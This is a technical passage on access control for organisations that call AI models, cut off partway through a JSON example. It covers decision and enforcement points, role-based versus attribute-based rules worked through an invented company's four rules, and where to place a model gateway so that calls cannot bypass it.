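# Access control for AI models: decision points, enforcement points, and the choice between roles and attributes

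## What has to be decided when someone calls a model, and which components decide it

Access control is the part of computer security that decides whether a caller may perform a particular action on a particular resource, and enforces that decision. ITU (2006), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divides it into the same two parts. An organisation that runs AI models on its own servers, or buys the use of them from a provider, faces such a decision every time a person or program sends a model an input.

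*Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 1996), an international framework for access control, gives the traditional list of what can go wrong: unauthorised use, disclosure, modification, destruction and denial of service. All five can happen with models. An employee runs a model built for security testing without a business reason (use). A confidential contract goes to a server in the wrong country (disclosure). Someone rewrites the standing instructions of a customer-service assistant (modification), or deletes a version that took weeks to train (destruction). A runaway script uses up the quota that other teams depend on (denial of service).

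The caller, or subject, is the person, program or agent that asks to use a model. An agent is software that uses a model to choose and carry out the steps of a task. The resource is what the caller asks for, which can be a model, one version of it, or an endpoint (the network address where callers reach it). An attribute is a named fact about the subject, the resource, the action or the circumstances, such as a department, the region where a model runs, or the time of day.

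### Authentication, authorization and filtering

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization establishes what that caller may do. When someone in marketing logs in successfully, the system still has to decide whether she may use the security model. People often confuse the two because one login screen seems to do both. ISO/IEC covers authentication in a separate part of the same series of standards, and *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) likewise treats it as a separate service, which the component that makes decisions may consult.

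Authorization still depends on authentication. Suppose a department shares one provider key among thirty people. The key authenticates the department's software but not the person using it, so a rule about personal clearance can't be applied. Authentication also varies in strength, and a rule can take that into account. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard format for requesting access decisions, includes an example in which the refusal contains a request for a stronger login. The caller signs in again with a stronger method and retries.

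Filtering differs from both. A content filter checks the text of an input for things like card numbers or requests to write malware, and it can do this without information about the sender. If two employees send identical text, such a filter gives both the same result, but access control may allow one request and deny the other. Many filters are statistical classifiers that sometimes make errors, whereas a rule that compares a clearance with a label always gives the same answer for the same values.

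The two are not fully separate, because some rules depend on a label marking a prompt as confidential, and a person or a program has to assign that label. If a classifier assigns it by reading the text, every rule that uses the label inherits the classifier's mistakes. Policy languages have long allowed rules of this kind. One of the main standards in the field, published by the industry consortium OASIS (2013), lists among its requirements that a decision can depend on the contents of a resource, as in a rule that lets people read records about themselves.

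### What a caller can ask for

Sending a prompt is the most common request, but a provider or internal platform may offer several others, and permission for one type of request should not include permission for the rest.

- **Fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on the organisation's own examples. The result is a new version, and so a new resource that needs rules of its own; it may also reproduce parts of the examples for people who could never have read them.
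- **File upload** places a document where the model can draw on it. The file may remain in storage after the call ends, which makes the question of where the storage is more pressing than for a single prompt.
- **Embedding** turns text into a list of numbers that software can use to search by meaning. The output looks harmless, but the text has travelled to the model all the same.
- **Changing the system prompt** alters the standing instructions that precede every user's input. One person's change affects everyone who uses the assistant.

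Gazitt and colleagues give the action its own field in a request, with a name and optional parameters, so a rule can treat these cases separately. But whoever writes the rules then has to account for each case, because a rule that forbids sending confidential prompts to a foreign server does not, as worded, cover a confidential file.

### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, such as "security analyst", and callers get the permissions when an administrator assigns them the role. When someone calls a model, the system checks whether they hold a role with the required permission.

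Attribute-based access control (ABAC) determines at each request whether to allow it, based on attributes of the caller, the resource, the action and the circumstances. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC)* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines ABAC as evaluating those attributes against policy, rules or relationships that describe the allowable operations.

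Roles and attributes overlap. OASIS treats a role as one attribute among others, and perhaps the one that rules use most often. The practical difference is how many roles an organisation has to create to express its rules using roles alone.

The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) is the OASIS standard for attribute-based rules and the requests and decisions that go with them. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source, general-purpose program that evaluates rules written in its own language, Rego.

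### The example company and its four rules

An invented company has 600 employees, 40 agents and four models:

- a general model on servers in the EU;
- the same general model on servers in the US;
- a security model, for work such as finding flaws in software, on servers in the US;
- a small model on the company's own servers in the EU.

Every caller has a department (one of six, including security), a region (EU or US), a clearance (public, internal or confidential, from lowest to highest) and an identity check that is either current or not. That makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible profiles. Every prompt is also labeled public, internal or confidential, so with four models there are 72 × 4 × 3 = 864 possible cases, however many people the company hires. Deciding access separately for each of the 600 employees would take 600 × 4 × 3 = 7,200 decisions, plus twelve more for each new hire.

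The company has four rules:

- **R1** permits a call if the caller's clearance is at least the prompt's label.
- **R2** denies a confidential prompt to a model outside the caller's region.
- **R3** denies the security model to anyone outside the security department or without a current identity check.
- **R4** lets an agent call a model only if the agent's own grant covers the call and the person it acts for could make the same call.

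The 864 cases cover people calling directly, so R1, R2 and R3 are enough to decide them. These rules can give conflicting results, so a combining algorithm is needed, which is a stated procedure for turning several results into one decision. If a denial always overrides a permit, the results are as follows.

| Model | Cases | Permit | Deny (R2 or R3) | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, EU | 216 | 132 | 36 | 48 |
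| General, US | 216 | 132 | 36 | 48 |
| Security, US | 216 | 11 | 201 | 4 |
| Small, EU | 216 | 132 | 36 | 48 |
| All | 864 | 407 | 309 | 148 |

The last column is easy to overlook when reading the rules in plain English. R1 permits calls by people with enough clearance, but it does not deny any calls. When someone with public clearance sends an internal prompt to the small model, no rule permits or forbids the call. The company intends a refusal in all 148 such cases, but it has to state this somewhere because R1 to R3 do not.

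The 11 permitted cases for the security model come from six of the 72 profiles, which cover security staff with a current check in two regions and at three clearance levels. Those six profiles give twelve combinations in which the clearance is at least as high as the label, and R2 removes one of them, the EU employee with a confidential prompt. The company may not have meant to stop its European security staff from sending confidential material to its only security model. Counting the permitted cases can help the company find such a restriction before it blocks an employee.

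R1 also differs from the older use of clearances. ISO/IEC defines a clearance as information about the caller that can be compared with the security label of the *target*, the thing the caller wants to reach, such as a file. R1 instead compares the clearance with the label of the prompt, which is text the caller already has. It therefore detects material that has already reached someone who should not have it, but only if the label is correct. An employee who retypes a confidential paragraph into an unlabelled window may bypass both R1 and R2.

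R4 differs from the others because an agent's call has two parties behind it, the agent and the person who set it to work. Security engineers call this delegation, where one party acts with authority received from another. In the 1996 framework, programs already make requests on behalf of people, and the program's own access information may limit those requests further, which is half of R4.

### One call, step by step

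An analyst in the finance department works in the EU, has confidential clearance and passed an identity check this morning. She pastes a draft of the quarterly results, labelled confidential, into a chat tool and selects the general model on US servers. OASIS describes the exchange that follows in fourteen steps, many of which are translation and lookup. The eight steps below are enough to follow this case, and they introduce the four main components.

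1. Staff in the security and legal departments write R1 to R4 at the **policy administration point (PAP)**, the place where people write, review and release rules, and make them available to the component that will evaluate them. They do this before any call, and again whenever a rule changes.
2. The analyst sends her prompt. The **policy enforcement point (PEP)** intercepts the call and holds it. Here the PEP is a model gateway, a proxy through which the company's calls to models pass.
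3. The PEP builds a decision request, which states who is calling, what action the caller wants to take and on which resource.
4. In XACML's design a context handler converts the request into one standard form. A mail program, a web server and a model gateway can then all use the same rules, although each has its own native format.
5. The **policy decision point (PDP)** receives the request. If a rule needs an attribute that the request lacks, the PDP requests it through the context handler from a **policy information point (PIP)**, a source of attribute values. The company has several: the personnel directory for department and region, a register of clearances, the login service for the identity check, and a catalogue that records where each model runs.
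6. The PDP evaluates the rules. The analyst's clearance equals the label, so R1 yields a permit. Her region is the EU and the model's is the US, so R2 yields a denial. R3 concerns only the security model and R4 only agents. The denial prevails.
7. The PDP returns the decision, together with any obligations, which are operations the PEP has to perform along with it, such as writing a log entry.
8. The PEP performs the obligations and refuses the call. The draft results never reach the US server.

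If she selects the EU copy of the same model instead, R2 no longer applies, the PDP returns a permit and the PEP forwards the prompt. The only attribute that differs between the two requests is the region of the resource.

Written in the format of Gazitt and colleagues, the request for the US copy looks like this:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "user",
    "id": "analyst@example.com",
    "properties": {
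      "department": "finance",
      "region": "EU",
      "clearance": "confidential",
      "check_current": true
    }
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "prompt",
    "properties": { "label": "confidential" }
  },
  "resource": {
    "type": "model",
    "id": "general-us",
    "properties": { "region": "US" }
  },
  "context": { "time": "2026-10-07T09:30+02:00" }
}
```

The answer contains the field `decision`, set to `false`, and optionally a reason, which can be worded differently for administrators and the user. This version of the request already contains every attribute the rules need. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorization systems keep no state and expect the PEP to supply all the attributes. With those systems, the lookups in step 5 happen before the PEP sends the request. Either way, the request does not include the prompt's text. The PDP needs the label, not the quarterly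 results, so the company can protect its confidential material without exposing it to another system.

The two standards allow different answers. The format of Gazitt and colleagues has two, true and false, and counts errors in evaluating a request as false. An XACML decision point can return four: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate when evaluation fails. Under an algorithm that only makes denials override permits, the 148 cases without an applicable rule return NotApplicable, and the PEP then has to refuse them. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), the draft of XACML's successor, gives an example in which a patient asks to read his own record, no rule matches, and a "deny-biased" PEP refuses the request.

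A prompt that arrives without a label also needs a decision. Yavatkar and colleagues require the PEP to contact the PDP even when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody can avoid the rules by leaving the information out. The example company's gateway therefore must not let unlabelled text through as if it were public.

Chat tools commonly send the whole conversation back to the model with every new turn, so a harmless fourth question is sent along with the confidential document from the first. The 1996 framework allows decisions to use information kept from earlier ones, and a gateway could apply that idea by giving each turn the highest label that has appeared so far. Another goal of the framework is for access control to respond when someone's authorization changes during access, for example when an agent works overnight for an employee whose clearance ended at six o'clock.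 If the gateway requests a new decision for each prompt, the change takes effect at the next prompt, provided the register of clearances is up to date. Yavatkar and colleagues also let the PDP notify the PEP, at any time, that an earlier decision has changed.

### Where the division comes from, and why it persists

The distinction between deciding on access and enforcing the decision is about thirty years old. ISO/IEC's framework has an access control decision function, which applies the rules to a request, and an access control enforcement function, which sits between the caller and the target and carries out the decision. ITU approved the same text as *Information technology* on 21 November 1995.

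The names now in use come from network engineering. *Policy Framework Architecture* (1999), a draft from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, lists four components that any policy system must have: an interface for writing rules, a repository to hold them, a decision point and an enforcement point. Yavatkar and colleagues then defined the PDP and the PEP for the narrow problem of deciding whether a router should reserve bandwidth for a particular flow of data. OASIS adopted both terms in XACML, noted which ISO function each corresponds to, and added the PIP and the PAP. Gazitt and colleagues cite XACML and the NIST guide by Hu and colleagues for the definitions of the PDP and the PEP.

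OASIS gives the fullest argument for separating decision points from enforcement points. In a large organisation, the information systems department, human resources, legal and finance each manage part of the security policy, and many separate systems enforce it. If staff configure each system by hand, changing the policy becomes "expensive and unreliable", and a complete view of the safeguards in force is almost impossible to get. OASIS offers no measurements for these claims, but they seem plausible, and Legg and Dangerville repeat the passage almost word for word in 2026, still as a description of current practice.

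The example company's calls to models start from a chat tool, a programming assistant, overnight scripts and 40 agents. Suppose the company opens an office in Canada, so that "region" takes a third value. If the rules are built into each tool, somebody has to find and edit R2 in all of them, and an auditor who asks who can reach the security model has to read every configuration. With one PDP, the staff at the PAP change the rule once. The chat tool only has to send a request and enforce the decision, so the people who maintain it do not need to understand R2.

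The drawbacks are that each call now waits for an additional exchange and that a mistake in a central rule takes effect everywhere at once. Yavatkar and colleagues, worried about delay, advised against having every device in a network contact a remote decision point. They allow the PDP to run on the same machine as the PEP, since the two are separate functions, not necessarily separate machines. They also suggest that policies which depend on local, more changeable conditions might be better applied there. XACML has no standard list of obligations, so the people who write the rules and the people who run the gateway must agree on what "log this call" requires. OASIS requires a conforming PEP to refuse access if it cannot carry out an obligation, so a misunderstanding can block legitimate work.

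A PDP also cannot control a call that never passes through a PEP. OASIS observes that vendors ship products with the widest possible privileges, to suit their most permissive customer, and that the buyer has to configure the restrictions. A model endpoint that accepts any valid key will answer the finance analyst's script directly, on US servers, regardless of R2, unless the company closes that route or puts a PEP on it.

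## Choosing between roles and attributes

The example company's rules use attributes such as clearance and region. Its administrators could instead try to get the same results by creating roles and assigning people to them. The choice affects how much work the rules take to set up, how well they continue to work when people change jobs, and how easily the company can tell an auditor who can use which model.

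### How role-based access control works

*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) gave the first formal model of role-based access control. It argued that this approach met the needs of non-military systems better than discretionary access control, in which the owner of a resource decides who may use it. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) divided the idea into a base model and optional additions. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) set out a draft standard based on the features that researchers and vendors already agreed on. The draft became the US standard INCITS 359 in 2004, according to NIST's *RBAC Library*.

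The core of the 2001 proposal has these parts:

- **Users, roles, operations and objects** are four sets. A role is a job function, and a permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects.
- **User assignment**, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, records who holds which role. One person can hold several roles, and one role can have many holders.
- **Permission assignment**, PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, records what each role allows.
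- **A session** belongs to one user, who activates some or all of her roles in it.

The permissions available in a session *s* are the union of the permissions of its active roles:

permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA }, taken over every role *r* active in *s*

In the example company, the objects are the four models. The rules depend on a prompt's label, so sending a public, an internal and a confidential prompt are three separate operations. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 permissions to assign.

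Sessions let people work with less than their full authority. A security engineer using the general model to shorten an email can leave her security role inactive, so a faulty script running in that session can't call the security model.

Two further parts are optional. A **role hierarchy** lets a senior role inherit the permissions of its juniors. In a general hierarchy, a role can inherit directly from several others, while a limited hierarchy allows each role only one immediate junior. **Separation of duty** limits how one person can combine conflicting roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues write a static constraint as a pair (*rs*, *n*), which means nobody may hold *n* or more of the roles in the set *rs*. If the company wants different people to write its access rules and approve their release, *rs* contains the roles "author" and "approver", and *n* is 2. A dynamic constraint has the same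 form but limits the roles active in a session, so one person may be both cashier and cashier's supervisor if she never acts as both at once.

Role inheritance complicates static separation of duty. If no one may hold both the "author" and "approver" roles, a person with a "head of policy" role that inherits from both breaks the constraint without holding either role directly. The proposal therefore counts inherited roles as well.

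Permissions in these models can only allow actions. Sandhu and colleagues call them "always positive" and treat a refusal as a constraint on the system. Ferraiolo and colleagues also leave out negative permissions, although they allow a product to add them. R2 and R3 are denials, so the company has to restate them as permissions. It gives EU staff a role that allows them to send confidential prompts only to EU servers, rather than forbidding them to send those prompts to US servers.

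### How attribute-based access control works

An attribute-based rule is a Boolean function, which takes the attributes of the caller, resource, action and circumstances and returns true or false. For a person calling a model, the company's rules come to this:

```
permit =
  clearance(user) >= label(prompt)
  AND NOT (label(prompt) = confidential
           AND region(user) != region(model))
  AND NOT (model = security
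           AND (department(user) != security
                OR NOT check_current(user)))
```

The three clauses are R1, R2 and R3. The expression is true in the 407 permitted cases and false in the other 457. The false cases include the 148 that no rule covered, because an expression of this kind can only be true or false.

Some systems let an action have attributes, and the request format in the previous section treated the prompt's label as one. The NIST guide by Hu and colleagues gives operations no attributes, only a fixed set of values. In its terms, "send a confidential prompt" is one of three operations, as it was for roles. This difference in notation doesn't change any decision.

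A caller's identity can serve as an attribute, just as a role can. The guide therefore treats an access control list, which names the people allowed to use a resource, as a special case of attribute-based control. In practice, using more attributes helps mainly because nobody has to enrol a caller for each resource in advance. Once a new analyst's attributes are on record, the existing access rule applies to her.

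The same applies to visitors from a partner firm, even if the company's administrators have never heard of them, as long as both firms mean the same thing by "confidential". Roles have a similar problem between organisations. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil note in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (2010) that roles must either fall under one administration or be defined consistently across several.

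### Do roles multiply?

The standard objection to roles is "role explosion". If access depends on several facts at once, an organisation may need a separate role for every combination. Kuhn and colleagues put the worst case at 2ⁿ roles for *n* yes-or-no attributes, and say that large organisations can end up with thousands. They give the same upper limit for attribute rules, so the worst case alone doesn't favour either scheme.

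The example company has 72 profiles, so it needs at most 72 roles. One more yes-or-no attribute, such as whether someone is a contractor, would double that to 144. But people with the same permissions can share a role, and R1 to R3 produce only eight distinct sets of permissions.

| Set | Clearance | Region | Security staff with a current check? | What the holder may send | Permissions | Profiles |
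|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public | Either | No | Public prompts to the three models other than the security model | 3 | 22 |
| B | Public | Either | Yes | Public prompts to all four models | 4 | 2 |
| C | Internal | Either | No | Public and internal prompts to the three models | 6 | 22 |
| D | Internal | Either | Yes | Public and internal prompts to all four | 8 | 2 |
| E | Confidential | EU | No | As C, plus confidential prompts to the two EU models | 8 | 11 |
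| F | Confidential | EU | Yes | As D, plus confidential prompts to the two EU models | 10 | 1 |
| G | Confidential | US | No | As C, plus confidential prompts to the US general model | 7 | 11 |
| H | Confidential | US | Yes | As D, plus confidential prompts to both US models | 10 | 1 |

The number is small because most differences between profiles don't affect access. R3 separates the security department from the rest, so the other five departments are interchangeable. Region matters only for confidential prompts, which people with lower clearance can't send.

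A hierarchy makes the eight roles easy to maintain. Administrators attach each of the 12 permissions once and add ten inheritance links between roles, instead of attaching permissions to roles 56 times (the total of the permissions column). Role D inherits from both B and C, so the company needs a product that supports a general hierarchy.

How quickly the number of permission sets grows depends on the rules. If the company requires a training course for the security model, profiles double to 144 but the sets stay at eight, because untrained security staff get the same permissions as their colleagues elsewhere. If it closes the small model to contractors, the sets double to 16, since every set includes some use of that model. An office in Canada raises the number of profiles to 108. The sets stay at eight if there is no Canadian model, but Canadian staff then can't send confidential prompts.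 Adding a Canadian general model raises the number of sets to ten.

Roles do multiply when a rule matches a caller to one of many resources. Suppose 200 project teams each fine-tune a model for their own use. One attribute rule covers them all by requiring the user's project to equal the model's project. A role-based system needs at least one role per project, and if R1 also applies, the system needs one for each combination of project and clearance, which comes to 600, as many as the company has employees.

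### Combinations and expiry

Even eight roles are awkward if administrators want each role to stand for a single fact. Suppose they create a "security staff" role and a "confidential clearance" role, and want only people who hold both to send confidential prompts to the security model. If they attach that permission to "security staff", a security trainee with public clearance gets it, and if they attach it to "confidential clearance", the finance analyst gets it. A session's permissions are the union of its roles' permissions, so holding both roles can't grant a permission that neither role contains.

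They therefore need a role for the combination, which is H in the table. F doesn't need one, because someone who holds both D and E already has exactly the permissions in F. Whoever assigns H has to verify department, clearance, region and identity check together. If the holder later loses her clearance, removing a role named "confidential clearance" isn't enough, because H also grants permissions that depended on that clearance.

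The identity check is harder because it expires. A plain role stays with its holder until somebody removes it, so the company needs a scheduled job that removes the role from people whose checks have expired and restores it after they renew. If the job runs hourly, someone can keep using the security model for almost an hour after their check expires. If 50 people in the security department renew their checks daily, the job may make up to 100 role changes a day even though nobody has moved to a different position. An attribute rule doesn't need this job because the decision point reads the check's status at each call.

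Roles are better suited to slower changes. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which indicated that the permissions attached to a role change more slowly than the people who hold it. The study also found that organisations wanted administrators who could add and remove people but had no authority to redefine the roles. If someone moves from marketing to security, an administrator with little technical knowledge can replace their old role with a new one.

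### Finding out who has access

An auditor may ask, before anyone has tried, who can send confidential prompts to the security model. NIST's guide calls this a "before the fact audit" and says that organisations often need one to show that they comply with a regulation. With roles, the audit takes two lookups, one to find the roles that contain the permission and one to find who holds those roles. In the example company, the answer is everyone in role H.

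Attributes provide no such list, so someone has to compute it. The guide warns that this may require simulating a request from every known subject. Kuhn and colleagues add that the simulation may have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order the live system uses, which can make it impossible to determine the risk attached to a particular job. This is the strongest argument for roles, and it matters most where many teams write rules for many systems.

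The example company is small enough to avoid the problem. A program can test all 864 cases almost instantly, or list what every employee can do today with 7,200 evaluations. Thirty more yes-or-no attributes would raise the number of cases to about 928 billion. Testing the employees would still take 7,200 evaluations, but the result would hold only for today's attribute values. For example, the list would omit a security engineer whose check lapsed last night, although she will regain access after she logs in this morning.

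Role-based products don't always make review easy either. Ferraiolo and colleagues require every system to show which roles a user has and which users a role has. They don't require systems to list a role's permissions, because many well-accepted products lacked that feature. Sandhu and colleagues describe the same gap in the Unix operating system, where finding a group's members is easy but finding what the group can open generally means searching every file. A company that chooses roles to make audits easier should check that its product can list a role's permissions as well as its members.

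### What the two schemes cost

Kuhn and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. A set of roles can take many months to design, but is then simple to administer and review. Attribute rules are quick to set up but harder to analyse and change. The paper reports no measurements to support this, and "many months" looks like an estimate from experience.

NIST's guide to attribute-based access control is cautious about adopting it. The guide warns that developing, deploying and maintaining such a system may cost more than it is worth in the long term, that adapting existing applications is a separate expense, and that managing attributes and rules may use up much of what an organisation saves by retiring its old system. It gives no figures for these costs. It also predicts that some people with critical work will unexpectedly lose access during the change, and it recommends starting with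 a limited set of resources.

Most of the upkeep comes from the attributes. Each one needs a definition, a list of allowed values and somebody responsible for keeping it correct. At the example company, the security office might maintain clearance while the personnel office maintains department and region. Roles depend on the same information, because whoever assigns role H needs all of it. That person does the work when assigning the role, and the assignment then stays in force until somebody reviews it.

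There is little measured evidence to guide the choice between roles and attributes. A 2002 economic study of role-based control by the Research Triangle Institute, listed in NIST's *RBAC Library*, attributed 44% of the technology's economic impact to NIST's research. That figure doesn't help a company estimate its own savings or compare roles with attributes. A company would learn more from counting its distinct permission sets, as in the table above, and estimating how often each attribute changes.

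### Combining roles and attributes

Kuhn and colleagues describe three ways to combine the schemes.

With **dynamic roles**, a program uses attributes to determine someone's current roles. The company could keep its eight roles and replace the scheduled job with this program, which would move an engineer from H to G when her check expires.

In an **attribute-centric** system, a role is just another attribute and no longer a collection of permissions. This is flexible, but as more attributes are added, the system quickly loses the administrative simplicity of roles, and access becomes difficult to review again.

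In a **role-centric** system, roles set the caller's maximum permissions and attributes can only reduce them. If *P* is the set of permissions from the active roles and *R* is the set that the attribute rules allow, the caller gets *P* ∩ *R*. An auditor can read the maximum from the roles without evaluating any attributes.

The example company could build a role-centric system in at least two ways. It could keep all eight roles, assign them regardless of the identity check, and add one rule that closes the security model to anyone whose check has expired. The roles would then give an accurate maximum for each person. Or it could have only two roles, "staff" with the nine permissions for the three ordinary models and "security staff" with all twelve, and leave clearance, region and the check to attribute rules. Both designs permit the same 407 cases, but simpler roles make the maximum less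 informative. With two roles, the list an auditor sees shows all 600 employees, including those with public clearance, as potentially able to send confidential prompts to three models.

To show the savings, Kuhn and colleagues imagine ten yes-or-no attributes, four that rarely change and six that change often. Using only roles or only rules could take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Using roles for the four stable attributes and rules for the other six takes at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. This calculation works only if the two groups of attributes can be considered separately. If each role had its own restrictions on working hours, for instance, the rules would have to take the role into account, and the total could rise towards 1,024. The two groups can be separated at the example company because an expired check has the same effect whatever someone's clearance or region.

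**Relationship-based access control** allows or denies a call based on how the caller is connected to the resource. A social network uses it to let someone's friends see her photographs. For models, it suits rules such as "members of any team in the department that owns this model may call it". The system stores each connection (person to team, team to department, department to model) and allows the call if it finds a path from the caller to the model. A simple attribute comparison can handle one connection, like the matching project names above, but longer chains and sharing between individuals are easier to express as relationships. Relationship-based control would add little for R1 to R3, which depend on labels and regions.

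### How a current platform grants access to single models

DataRobot sells a platform for building and running AI applications, which call language models through a gateway. DataRobot's *LLM gateway management* describes rules at three levels: the provider that runs a model on its servers, the publisher that created it, and the individual model. Each rule allows or denies access for the whole organisation, a group or one user. Several providers can offer the same model, each on its own servers, so an administrator can treat the copies separately.

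DataRobot's *LLM gateway permissions and evaluation* sets out the procedure for each request:

1. The gateway looks for rules on the model itself. If there are none it looks at the publisher, and then at the provider. It uses the first level that has any rule and ignores the others. If no level has a rule, it refuses.
2. At that level it collects every rule that matches the user, her groups or her organisation. It refuses if any of them is a denial, and also if none of them allows access. Otherwise it lets the request through.

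A rule at a more specific level takes priority, but only specificity about the model counts. A rule that allows Bob personally does not override a rule at the same level that denies his group.

The procedure can lock out more people than an administrator intends. If a company allows everyone to use a provider and then denies the engineering group one of its models, the whole company loses access to that model, because the model now has its own rule and no rule at that level allows anyone. DataRobot documents this case and advises adding a second rule on the model that allows the whole organisation.

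If the provider's rules also denied access to contractors, the new rules on the model replace that denial, so contractors who aren't in engineering can use the model. An administrator who adds rules to a single model should therefore copy any denials that are still needed from the level above.

These rules handle the part of R3 that concerns departments. If the only rule on the security model allows the security group, the gateway refuses everyone else. But a rule contains only the decision, the type of caller and the caller's name, with no field for a prompt's label or the status of an identity check. The gateway's permissions therefore can't express R1 or R2. The company could approximate R2 by denying EU staff all US models, but this would block 65 cases that its rules permit, 60 on the general model and five on the security model. The company would do better to use the gateway's groups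 to decide which models people can reach at all, and have a separate decision point compare labels, clearances and regions.

A user who is denied access sees an error saying that the model was not found in the catalogue. This avoids revealing which models exist, but the user can't tell whether she lacks permission or mistyped the name, so the help desk needs another way to check.

### Which scheme to choose

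Attributes are the better choice for the example company. R1 and R2 compare facts about the caller with facts about the prompt and the model, the identity check changes too often for manual role assignment, and there are few enough cases to list all 864 for an auditor. A company with only R3 and no expiring check could manage well with two roles.

| Circumstances | Scheme they favour |
|---|---|
| A few stable job functions, each needing a fixed set of models | Roles |
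| Auditors who need lists of access in advance, across many systems | Roles, or roles narrowed by attributes |
| Rules that compare the caller with the prompt or the model, such as R1 and R2 | Attributes |
| Conditions that change during the day, such as an identity check | Attributes, dynamic roles, or roles narrowed by attributes |
| Callers from partner organisations whom nobody can enrol in advance | Attributes, if both sides agree on definitions |
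| Many project models, each open only to its own team | Attributes for a direct match; relationships for nested teams or personal sharing |
| Nobody available to keep attribute values correct | Roles, with regular reviews |
| A gateway that accepts only users and groups | Groups for access to each model, with a separate decision point for other conditions |

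## Placing the enforcement points

A decision point can't control calls that never reach an enforcement point, so the company has to choose where to place its enforcement points and then block any routes that bypass them.

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for such a component is the reference monitor, an idea that goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks attempts by people or programs to use a resource, and it has to meet three requirements:

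- It checks every attempt, because there is no other route to the resource.
- Callers can't alter it, its rules or its records.
- It is small and simple enough for someone to verify that it works.

Engineers often call the first requirement complete mediation, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *Protection of Information*, a summary of their principles, states it as "all accesses must be verified".

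Common setups can cause the example company to fail each requirement. A team with its own provider key can reach the model without going through the enforcement point. If a programming assistant checks the rules on an employee's laptop, that employee can alter the assistant. A gateway that also handles billing, caching and prompt templates may have too much code for anyone to review, which is one reason to keep the rules in a separate decision point.

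### Four places for an enforcement point

**In the application.** The chat tool can identify the logged-in user. If the user attaches a file from the document system, the tool can also read the file's label before the contents become plain text. But it may have only the name of the model it requests, so it can't apply R2 if a gateway later selects the EU or US copy. Each application also needs its own enforcement point.

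**In a model gateway.** One gateway can serve all the company's applications, and it can determine the region because it chooses the model. It depends on the applications for the other information it needs. If the chat tool uses one service key for everyone, the gateway can't apply R1, which requires the user's clearance, so the chat tool has to forward proof of the user's login along with the label.

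An enforcement point in the provider's access management can check the key or account behind a call and the model it requests. This check covers every call made with the company's keys, even those that bypass the gateway. But if the gateway uses one key for everyone, the provider can't tell a lawyer from a security engineer, and it has no access to the company's labels. Its controls therefore suit broad limits, such as which models a key can call. If the provider supports that restriction, the company can use one key for the general model and another for the security model, so a leaked general key doesn't give access to the security model.

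The company can check access **in the server that runs the model**, but it controls only one such server, the one for its small model. A check there applies to every call that reaches the server, whatever its route through the network, and can identify exactly which model will run. Like the gateway, the server needs to get the caller's identity and the label from elsewhere. It is simpler for the server to accept connections only from the gateway and leave the rules to the gateway.

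| Place | Caller | Prompt's label | Model finally used | Calls that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Known from the login | Often known from the document | Only the requested model | Calls from other tools and scripts |
| Gateway | Known if the application forwards it | Known if the application forwards it or a classifier assigns it | Known if the gateway makes the final choice | Calls made directly with a provider key; models on laptops |
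| Provider's access management | Only the key or account | Unknown | Known | Private accounts; other providers; models on laptops |
| Model server | Known if the gateway forwards it | Known if the gateway forwards it | Known | Copies of the model on other machines |

For the example company, the gateway is the best place to apply R1 to R4, since it is the only one of the four places that can have all the necessary facts for every model. The applications can support it by supplying identities and labels, and the providers and the small model's server can support it by refusing calls that don't come from the gateway.

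### How calls miss the gateway

Suppose the marketing team bought a provider key for a trial last year and put it in a script. The script still works, and it sends everything directly to US servers. To prevent this, the company revokes the team's key and lets only the gateway hold provider keys. Employees and agents then authenticate to the gateway, which adds the provider's key when it forwards a permitted call. This makes the gateway a more valuable target, since someone who breaks into it can take every key.

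An employee can still open a private account with a provider after the company revokes its keys, so the company can also block outbound traffic to providers' addresses from everything except the gateway. This stops direct calls from the office network, and from company laptops if their traffic passes through that network, but not from personal phones. The list of blocked addresses must be updated as new providers appear, so it is safer to allow only approved destinations from the servers that run scripts and agents.

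An employee can download a model whose files are public and run it offline on a laptop, so requests to the model never pass through the gateway or the firewall. The company can restrict which software people install on its own laptops, but on other machines it has to rely on controls over the documents themselves.

A call can also break a rule after the gateway has let it through. Many gateways can switch to a fallback model when the first choice is overloaded. Suppose a lawyer in the EU sends a confidential contract to the general model on EU servers. The decision point permits the call, the EU servers fail to respond, and the gateway retries on the US copy. The permit was for the EU copy, which is a different resource, and R2 forbids the call to the US copy.

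This affects 12 of the 132 cases that the rules permit on the EU copy of the general model. All 12 involve EU staff with confidential prompts, and R2 denies them on the US copy. But R2 exists to stop these calls, and they would leave the EU during an outage, when administrators are busy with something else. The gateway should get a new decision whenever the model changes. Using the company's small model as the fallback would avoid refusals in this example, because the rules permit the same 132 cases there.

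### Asking for several decisions at once

A gateway can request decisions for its fallback models in advance. The Authorization API by Gazitt and colleagues, which the OpenID AuthZEN working group completed in January 2026, allows several questions in one message. The gateway states the shared facts once and then lists the resources:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "user",
    "id": "lawyer@example.com",
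    "properties": {
      "department": "legal",
      "region": "EU",
      "clearance": "confidential",
      "check_current": true
    }
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "prompt",
    "properties": { "label": "confidential" }
  },
  "context": { "time": "2026-10-07T14:05+02:00" },
  "evaluations": [
    { "resource": { "type": "model", "id": "general-eu",
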